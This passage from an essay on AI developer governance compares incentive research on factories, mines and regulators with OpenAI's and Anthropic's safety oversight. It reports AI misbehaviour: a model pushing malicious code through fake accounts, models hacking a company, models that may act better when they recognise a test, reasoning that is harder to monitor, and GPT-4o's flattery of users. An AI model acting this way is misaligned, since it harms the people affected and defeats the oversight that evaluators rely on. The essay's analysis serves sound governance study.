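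Outside investors also have some power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of the voting power outside the Foundation can together remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. Fried and Reiter think this gives investors little influence, because the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements. Not For Private Gain argues that it weakens the Foundation's control, since investors could remove the directors who care most about the mission. Both may be right, because a director might give way to investors to avoid a public dismissal, even if the replacement would hold the same views.

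The agreements with the states do little about the overlap between the two boards. Directors who sit on both must take annual training in their separate duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. OpenAI also had a year to find a second Foundation director who would stay off the company's board, and met that condition by appointing Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published by critics in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams. But Not For Private Gain found no changes to the mission after the restructuring, so it rated OpenAI as compliant with its promise to keep the mission unchanged.

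### What the committee gets to see

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, rather than the committee, then makes the first decision about whether the model is safe enough to release. So the person who first judges a model's safety is also responsible for the company's revenue, the combination of tasks that incentive theorists warn against.

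The committee can object only to what it knows about. As its chair, Kolter is entitled to any safety information the company's board receives, but this does not help if managers don't inform the board either. The directors say OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without telling them beforehand.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter has since partly answered him by testifying that the committee formally requested the delay of a model twice, caused other delays by asking for more data, and met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain could not find out when or why the committee intervened, so outsiders cannot judge whether two formal delays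 were too many or too few. Kolter gave this evidence only because Elon Musk had taken OpenAI to court.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain tried to check whether OpenAI had kept to 20 terms of its agreements with the states.

| Assessment | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation can appoint and remove directors; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a contractual approval right; managers meet the attorney general's staff |
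| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the Foundation has the staff it needs; most directors are independent |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The company publishes an annual report; a second director serves only on the Foundation's board |

The group could confirm only a quarter of the terms from public evidence. Many of its "presumed" ratings mean it had seen no sign of a breach.

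It questioned OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only clause because of several safety incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. These incidents are weak evidence of a breach, because the clause governs what directors consider, and a model can escape a test even if every director thinks only of humanity. Similarly, a year without incidents would not prove that the directors had ignored profit. An overseer would learn more from the reasons directors recorded when they made a decision. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require such records for important safety decisions.

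The committee may also lack the staff to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors. The group found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". If the two organizations work that way in practice, the committee depends on the company it oversees for both facts and analysis.

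Christiano's arrival gave the committee more expertise in AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and stressed that these numbers were subjective. He did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought the company could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and because he hoped to help the committee oversee the company.

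Christiano's reasoning also shows that directors can still disagree widely after they set profit aside. Someone who accepted his estimates might vote to halt every new model. Christiano himself thinks that developers should slow down as necessary, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would take coordination within and between countries. A director who cared only about the mission could agree with either view. Christiano asks outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's delays cannot meet that standard until OpenAI explains them.

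### Who could enforce the ranking

Not For Private Gain notes that, in principle, the two attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Under the memorandum, a San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent.

Enforcement would be difficult. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review matters that require 21 days' notice, such as a change in the company's mission or in who controls it. Releasing a model doesn't require that notice, so the memorandum provides no money for experts to examine one. Jennings's review of the restructuring took more than a year, even with help from outside lawyers and a financial adviser. A dangerous model could cause harm long before a similar review was finished.

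The prospect of a lawsuit may still deter directors. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is investigating the July hack. But an attorney general who sued over a release would have to show that the directors had neglected the mission, and they could reply that they had judged the release good for humanity.

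Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its original mission himself. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, accusing them of abandoning the mission and profiting from it. After a three-week trial in May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the case. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

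The jurors decided only the question of timing. Michigan Public (2026) points out that they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and not technical. It defeated Musk's claims, but neither side can cite it as a finding about whether OpenAI kept its promises. It also gives no guidance on how a court would interpret the mission-only clause, which OpenAI adopted more than a year after Musk sued.

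## Measured output and unmeasured safety in other industries and agencies

Outsiders can verify little of what OpenAI's directors do about safety. Researchers know much more about factories, nursing homes and coal mines, because someone has counted the defects, injuries and deaths there as well as the output. They can use these counts to test the prediction that people under strong pressure to raise a measured result will neglect an unmeasured one.

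### Faster work and hidden defects

The closest test of the incentive model is *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), which studied packaging and simple assembly jobs in five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of the goods for defects and did not record who made the defective ones. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item and did not tell the workers.

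Each of the 126 workers spent about one day with a bonus and one day without it, and half had the bonus first. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. With the bonus, workers produced 16% more per hour and their defect rate rose by 72%. Most of the change came from workers who normally earned a fixed wage.

| Usual pay | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
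|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29% | +97% |
| Piece rate | +4% | Not statistically significant |

The second row does not show that piece rates are harmless. In the model, people on piece rates have already moved effort away from quality, so another bonus displaces less. The factories also chose how each worker was paid, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. And on a single bonus day, workers have time to rush, but managers have little time to notice the defects and respond.

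Many similar studies have found little or no harm to quality. Hong and colleagues list several, including an earlier experiment that two of them ran at one of the same factories. In that experiment, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the results it rewarded without harming the others that researchers measured. In a study of American windscreen fitters paid by the piece, workers had to redo faulty installations at their own expense.

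In an experiment, an economics journal paid its referees to report on time, and they worked faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, remained as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

Together these results suggest that a bonus for output does the most damage when nobody can trace poor work to the person who did it. Workers whose poor work can be traced to them have a reason to protect quality even without a bonus for it.

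### Nursing homes with some published scores

In April 2002 the US government began publishing selected quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and it extended this nationwide that November. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home, most of which the scores did not cover. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that homes improved on the measures the government published and got worse on others. The homes showed no sign of having cut staff or other resources, so they seem to have shifted effort from unpublished aspects of care to published ones.

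Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, and compares changes in the six states with changes elsewhere over the same months. The share of residents with bowel or bladder problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. Two of the five scores improved significantly, and the other three barely moved. Meanwhile, inspectors found an average of 1.2 more violations per visit.

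The extra violations mostly concerned residents' quality of life and the homes' administration. Violations in medical and personal care, the area most of the scores came from, hardly changed. Lu suggests that work to improve the published scores helped with some related tasks and took staff away from others. The model predicts this pattern when some tasks are complements and others are substitutes.

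The data cover less than six months of the policy, so they show only how homes reacted at first. Lu also warns against concluding that care got worse overall, because the published measures may be the ones that matter most to residents' health.

The study is relevant to companies with a mission because about a fifth of the homes were nonprofits, which have no shareholders. They had fewer violations than the for-profit homes to begin with, but they shifted their effort towards the published scores just as much. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects. A legal form may therefore raise an organisation's general standard of care without preventing it from favouring the aspects that are measured.

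Later research shows nursing homes adapting to inspections as well. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) finds that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same cycle. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nearly all the improvements vanish as soon as an inspection ends. But the resulting ratings still predict which homes are better. A measure that every organisation is trying to game can therefore remain useful for comparing them, even when it exaggerates how good they all are.

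### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Listed companies face strong pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. When eBay missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent per share, its share price fell 22%. Companies that exactly meet their forecast, or beat it by a cent or two, are the most likely to have taken extra steps to reach it. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether workers at these companies were less safe as a result.

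The researchers matched profit reports with official injury records from 2002 to 2011, covering 868 companies and more than 35,000 workplace-years. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), reports that the injury rate was about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts than at other companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%. It also reports typical rates of one injury a year for every 24 employees at the companies under the most pressure and one for every 27 elsewhere.

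At the companies under pressure, injuries were higher when output per worker rose and when spending that managers could easily cut fell. Both patterns are consistent with people working faster and safety training or supervision suffering. The evidence about spending is indirect because companies do not disclose what they spend on safety. Companies that just meet their forecasts may also differ from others in ways the study could not observe.

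The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies that depended on government contracts, since a bad safety record can disqualify a bidder. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing a remedy, because in each case someone had given managers a reason to care about injuries while they were trying to meet the forecast.

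Lack of money can have a similar effect. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied 43,721 workplace-years at 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year. They caution that this alone is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since a badly run company might have both.

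Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the 2007–08 credit crisis, which hit companies whose debts were about to fall due, and swings in the oil price, which affected the non-oil plants of oil companies. The results imply that injuries fall by about 8% to 12% when a company's cash flow rises by one standard deviation. The oil test is the weakest, because it rests on only 19 affected companies. An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

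If executives were paid fixed salaries instead of bonuses, a company short of cash might still postpone training or repairs, because the benefits come slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors. It might do so even at a loss to its owners, since Cohn and Wardlaw find that a company's value is about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate.

### What coal mines gave up

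In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (2015), Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues tried to measure how much output a mine must give up to become safer. They used 24,035 quarterly records from American underground mines between 2000 and 2012, a period with five disasters that each killed at least five people. They reasoned that a disaster makes future accidents costlier for other mines in the same state, because the public will be quicker to blame negligence. They compared what happened at those other mines after a disaster with what happened at a mine after a death there.

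| Change, relative to the average | After a disaster at another mine in the state | After a death at the mine itself |
|---|---|---|
| Coal produced per hour, second year | −11% | Not significant |
| Less severe accidents, second year | −18% | −14% |
| Deaths, second year | −80% | Not significant |
| Government inspections, first year | No clear change | +31% |

The fall in deaths is uncertain, because deaths were already unusually low in some of the quarters before a disaster. The other figures in the middle column are more reliable. Mining companies in the affected states also employed more managers, which suggests they were organising work differently, not just slowing down. The safety gains do not seem to have lasted beyond the second year.

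The researchers valued a life at $6.5 million, based on studies of wages in risky jobs. At that value, the safety gains were worth $1.93 per hour of work, while the lost output cost $4.84. By this estimate, regulation had already pushed the mines past the point where further precautions were worth their cost, even before the disasters. Shifting effort towards output is therefore not always a mistake. It depends on how much safety other measures already provide.

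*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found a similar tradeoff in coal mines after regulators issued their most serious category of violation. Injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%.

Other industries have avoided a trade-off between revenue and safety. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite a study in which randomly assigned safety inspections reduced injuries without any loss of sales or jobs. They cite another in which American nuclear plants became both safer and more efficient after the electricity market was opened to competition. A reactor that shuts down because of a fault sells no electricity, so its owner has a commercial reason to prevent faults. Whether revenue and safety conflict depends on the technology and on who loses money when something goes wrong.

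Most of these studies count accidents. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) also counts violations that had not yet hurt anyone and classifies them by how likely an accident was, which brings it closer to addressing the problem of rare catastrophes. It uses data on 4,257 coal mines over nearly four decades to compare the same mines under private owners and under companies listed on a stock exchange.

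Mines produced 13% more coal per hour when listed companies owned them. Violations involving unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, but Gilje and Wittry found no evidence of more recklessness about the most likely accidents. Deaths also rose. The extra violations were concentrated in the mines whose productivity had risen most, and in years when the price of coal was falling. In such years, shareholders cannot easily tell whether poor profits come from the market or bad management, so managers have the most to gain from producing more.

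Companies do not buy mines at random, although safety and output showed no particular trend before the mines changed hands. Private owners may also have been unusually careful, since the difference appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, where owners and managers were likely to know the miners. Still, the pattern is worrying for AI because the managers seem to have cut back on the precautions whose absence would probably go unnoticed.

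### Agencies with two missions

Government agencies can show the same neglect even without profits or bonuses. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the law professor Eric Biber argues that agencies systematically underperform on secondary goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main one. The US Forest Service, for example, can measure its timber sales much more easily than the value of healthy wildlife habitat. Biber relies on case studies, which make this explanation plausible but cannot show how large the effect is or how often agencies avoid it.

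A common remedy is to give each mission its own agency, similar to the incentive model's solution of giving each task to a different manager. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought promoting nuclear power weakened safety regulation, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and promotion.

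Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator. Many of its staff had come from the old agency, and the new legal mandate did not immediately change how they worked. More recently the regulator has faced the opposite complaint, that it holds back nuclear power by demanding too much. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, so after half a century the agency is again expected to pay some attention to a goal besides safety.

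The Minerals Management Service leased offshore drilling sites, collected billions of dollars in royalties and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Many people blamed the agency's interest in revenue, and by October 2011 the government had divided it into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue.

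Christopher Carrigan, a scholar of public policy, questions that diagnosis in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). He finds that American regulators with other duties scored worse in official ratings of their programmes than agencies that only regulated. But at the Minerals Management Service, the people who collected royalties already worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling. Carrigan puts more weight on the politicians and voters who wanted more offshore oil. If he is right, those politicians and voters could have put the same pressure on a separate safety agency.

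The results of the split are inconclusive. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. There has not been another spill as large, but this is weak evidence in the bureau's favour because such spills were rare before the split too.

Neither case shows that separation is useless, since a regulator that earns nothing from the industry has one less reason to be lenient. But its staff, its budget and the people who can overrule it also affect how strict it is, and dividing an agency leaves these mostly unchanged.

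### Bonuses for safety and security

Companies often respond to a scandal by tying pay to the goal they neglected. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 Max in flight. In March, Boeing told employees in its commercial aircraft division that safety and quality would determine 60% of their annual bonus. Until then, financial results had determined 75%, and operational goals, including safety, had determined the rest.

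This was a large change, but nobody can tell how much difference it made, because Boeing also replaced its chief executive in 2024 and the US aviation regulator capped its output of the planes at 38 a month. The regulator raised that limit only in October 2025. The limit directly restricted production, the goal that competes with safety, and a factory that can't speed up has less reason to skip an inspection, whatever its bonus scheme. Under the new scheme, staff can improve their score by recording fewer defects as well as by making fewer, a weakness the production limit doesn't have.

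Microsoft made a smaller change. In April 2024 a US government review board called its security culture inadequate, after hackers had broken into officials' email accounts. Microsoft then announced that security would determine a third of the individual-performance portion of its top executives' annual bonuses. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and he received about $5 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have earned. But his total pay rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly because of his share awards. He therefore had far more to gain from a higher share price than from a good security rating.

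Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that such schemes usually work. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), they examined chief executives' pay at the large American companies in the S&P 100 index. About half the companies used some environmental or social measure, typically covering a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, such as workforce diversity or accident rates. Bebchuk and Tallarita use the multitask argument against these measures, warning that a bonus for one aspect of workers' welfare could leave workers worse off overall.

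They also found that outsiders could rarely tell whether the targets were demanding. A board that wants to pay its chief executive more can choose a social target that the company would have met anyway. Profit targets can also be too easy, but investors can compare them with the accounts.

These objections are strongest when a measure is narrow or secret, and weaker against a bonus for an outcome that outsiders can count, such as injuries. The insurance premiums and government contracts in Caskey and Ozel's study worked much like such a bonus, with the advantage that the company's own board could not set the target.

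### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

The best evidence for any of the remedies comes from a trial of better measurement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

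About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

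The plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most to fear from the regulator. All three parts of accountability were present: somebody could observe the emissions, the law set a limit, and the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded it. The trial repaired the first part, which allowed the regulator to enforce the limit.

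The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeated checks. The trial also concerned pollution, which a competent engineer can measure with an instrument in a chimney. The auditors already knew how to measure it but had lacked a reason to report it honestly.

Showing an existing measure to people with more power can also help. A 2010 US law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mining regulator already published these records, but the law made investors and journalists more likely to see them. Gilje and Wittry cite research showing that safety then improved at those mines, while output per worker fell.

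### How much carries over to AI developers

The figures of 12% for injuries and 72% for faulty clocks are little help in predicting how much revenue targets would reduce the safety of AI models. But the circumstances in which neglect appeared may carry over to AI: work that no one could trace, precautions whose benefits came slowly, and hazards unlikely to be discovered soon.

These fields probably understate the problem in one respect, because their injuries may be frequent enough for an increase to be detected. Suppose a manufacturer with 10,000 employees normally has 400 injuries a year. If pressure to meet a profit forecast raised injuries by 12%, it would have 448. Chance alone would usually change the total by only about 20 in either direction, so a careful observer might notice the increase within a year or two.

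Catastrophes are too rare for that. In the earlier example of careful and careless executives, ten years without an accident was weak evidence about any one of them, and pooling a whole industry's records would not help much. If commercial pressure doubled the yearly risk at each of five AI developers from 1% to 2%, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years would still be 36%, compared with 61% if the risk had stayed at 1%. If a catastrophe did occur, the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

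Deaths at a coal mine of average size are too rare to judge its managers by. At the average death rate in Gowrisankaran and colleagues' data, such a mine would have one about every 18 years. The researchers could measure changes in safety because they had hundreds of mines to compare. Inspectors could classify hazards by how likely they were to cause an accident because they had a long history of accidents to learn from. More than 100,000 people have died in American coal mines since 1900. AI has only a few leading developers to compare and, fortunately, no such history of accidents.

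The victims also differ. A miner or factory worker can join a union, demand higher wages for dangerous work or claim compensation that raises the employer's insurance costs. Those pressures probably reduced the effects in these studies. Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm have no such dealings with its developer.

Some differences favour AI. A developer can run a model through thousands of simulated emergencies before releasing it, whereas a mine operator cannot repeatedly collapse a mine to learn when it will fail. If failures in those tests predict failures in ordinary use, they could be frequent enough for developers to count as a measure of safety, as factories count injuries. Such results call for caution, because care in the nursing homes improved for the inspectors but did not stay improved. They are still worth considering, because the inspections did identify the better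 homes.

AI developers may also resemble the nuclear plants more than the mines when it comes to the kinds of safety that customers notice. The unlikely accidents in the coal mines are a closer parallel to dangers that customers do not notice and that may never happen.

Some of these remedies transfer better than others. Regulators could have outside testers assigned and paid independently of the developer, as in Gujarat. The testers would then have one less reason to write a flattering report, but they would still need to know what to look for. A limit on the competing activity, like the cap on Boeing's production, does not require a measure of safety, though someone still has to decide when to lift it. Bonuses are the least promising remedy because they require both a good measure of safety and a board that wants the measure to be demanding.

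## What AI developers measure, reward and give up

According to incentive theory, people neglect safety for revenue when the two tasks compete, revenue brings strong rewards, safety is hard to measure, the same person is responsible for both, and few people would do the safety work for its own sake. In 2025 and 2026, the leading AI developers clearly met the conditions about rewards and measurement. The other three held only for some kinds of safety work.

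### What growth is worth to the people in charge

Anthropic had to disclose its top executives' pay when it went public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $18 million for 2025 and Daniela Amodei, the president, $16.4 million, mostly in shares and options, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). Each now has a salary of $1.4 million. In 2026 the board promised them more shares, some on condition that they stay at the company and some on condition that it went public. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, adds that these shares arrive in quarterly instalments over several years. Neither article mentions any pay that depends on revenue or safety.

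These terms are mild by the standards of the multitask model, because an executive who will receive the same number of shares whatever happens this quarter has no target to chase. SpaceX, by contrast, gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion shares tied to targets for the company's market value and to goals such as a colony on Mars. Someone just short of a target like that may gamble to reach it, because they lose nothing more by falling further behind.

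But Anthropic's founders already own so many shares that the terms of new grants hardly matter. At the offering price of $83, a 1% change in the share price changes each founder's wealth by about $200 million, more than 140 times the Amodeis' annual salary. If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, a 1% change is still worth about $40 million to each.

The pledge is not legally binding. It may also weaken the incentive less than it seems to, because a founder who hopes to fund cancer research has as much use for a higher share price as one who wants to spend the money on themselves.

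Other early shareholders also planned to keep most of their stake in the company's growth. They planned to sell about 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

OpenAI is still private and need not publish its executives' pay in the same detail. More is known about what some of its leaders gain from its growth through shares in other companies. *OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' review, uses evidence from Musk's lawsuit to report that Sam Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

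Those stakes reward OpenAI's leaders for buying computing power rather than for selling subscriptions. Rewarding either could affect safety in much the same way, because a company that has paid for chips has to find a profitable use for them.

### What a delay costs

Safety and revenue compete most directly when a finished model is waiting for more tests. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Rohan Sharma, who advises on international AI standards, proposes that before a board approves any launch, it should ask its finance chief to work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including the effects on computing bills, promises to customers, cash and executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board can't afford to use its power to pause.

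Anthropic would pass that test easily. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash before the public offering at $131 billion. If holding back a new model for 90 days cost a fifth of a quarter's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of that cash. It could survive losing the whole quarter's revenue.

Slow growth over several years would be much harder for Anthropic to survive than a bad quarter. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even $417 billion is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company has in effect bet that it will grow quickly, so the greater danger is a delay that lets a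 rival take its customers for good.

### Revenue has accountants

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to figures Lévesque takes from its filings. Mowshowitz nonetheless calls the company profitable, because it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. He also dismisses a reported loss of about $80 billion, which arose when the company had to revalue some of its debt because its share price rose. Accounting rules define each of these figures, and a reader can work out why they differ, though people can argue about which best describes the company's profit.

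Safety has no formal standards equivalent to those accountants had long before Anthropic existed. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offered to help developers establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

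Even a count of incidents means little without an agreed definition of an incident. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models and promised to track such behaviour regularly (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Both numbers may be right, since they measure different things. If the total doubles next year, that could mean that the models are more dangerous, that customers used them twice as much, or that the companies got better at detecting incidents.

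An incident in July 2026 showed a difficulty with simulating emergencies before a release, which had looked like AI's great advantage over mining. During one of the AI Security Institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. When the institute tried the scenario on other models, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

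The disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who wants to measure safety with test results. A model might misbehave in 10% of runs when it does not recognise a test and never when it does.

| Model | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| New model, same faults | 80% | 2% | 10% |
| New model, better trained | 20% | 2% | 2.5% |

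The two new models have the same score, although one is four times as dangerous as the other in ordinary use. More testing of the same kind would not reveal which one is more dangerous, because this error, unlike random error, does not average out over many tests. A board that rewarded managers for the falling score might therefore be rewarding them for no improvement in safety.

Monitoring models as they work has also become less reliable. Companies commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are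 weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Progress that makes an AI model worth more to customers can also make its safety harder to measure, whereas inspectors' methods in the coal mines did not get worse when a mine produced more coal.

Measurement can itself be risky. After its July incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests while it tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) announced in early October that most of the institute's testing could resume. The pause was sensible, but while it lasted there was less independent evidence about new models' most dangerous abilities.

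### An update that users liked

The best-documented case of an AI developer putting good metrics ahead of a well-founded doubt is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. Its results on the standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its term for the flattery, so it had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

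The post-mortem traces part of the fault to training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another reward that had kept the flattery in check. Users' approval, which was easy to count, twice displaced something that was hard to measure, first good advice during training and then the testers' unease when managers met about the launch.

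OpenAI does not mention revenue in its account. Managers who wanted only to please users, and had no bonus at stake, might have made the same mistake, because it is hard to overrule a favourable number on a hunch. But a company would rather admit to a gap in its tests than to greed. Satisfied users are also a company's best source of revenue, so the two explanations partly overlap.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if it could not fully quantify them and the other figures looked good. The rule is sensible for a company that cannot measure everything it cares about, but it is hard for outsiders to check because they will not usually hear about blocked launches.

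The error lasted only a few days because it affected users, and they complained. Users would not have complained about a fault that made a model slightly more useful to someone planning an attack.

### One person with both jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed giving an unmeasured task to someone else. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully done this at the top. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. Having a second official divides the job a little, but Sharma thinks investors should still ask how a disagreement among managers, the board and the trust would end.

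Below board level, the companies do have specialists. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its specialists, and *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that the company dissolved in about two years. OpenAI dissolved the last, Preparedness, shortly before its models hacked another company in July 2026. When the company broke up the first, Superalignment, in 2024, it said it was integrating the work more closely with the rest of its research.

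That explanation could be right, since separating tasks can harm coordination. But a safety researcher who sits with the engineers may report to a manager whose own success depends on the launch. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know how many people worked on safety afterwards, how much computing power they had, and who decided on their promotion.

The theory's remaining condition is that few people would do safety work without extra pay, and it fits these companies least well. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about its direction. Both companies have attracted researchers who care a great deal about the dangers of AI.

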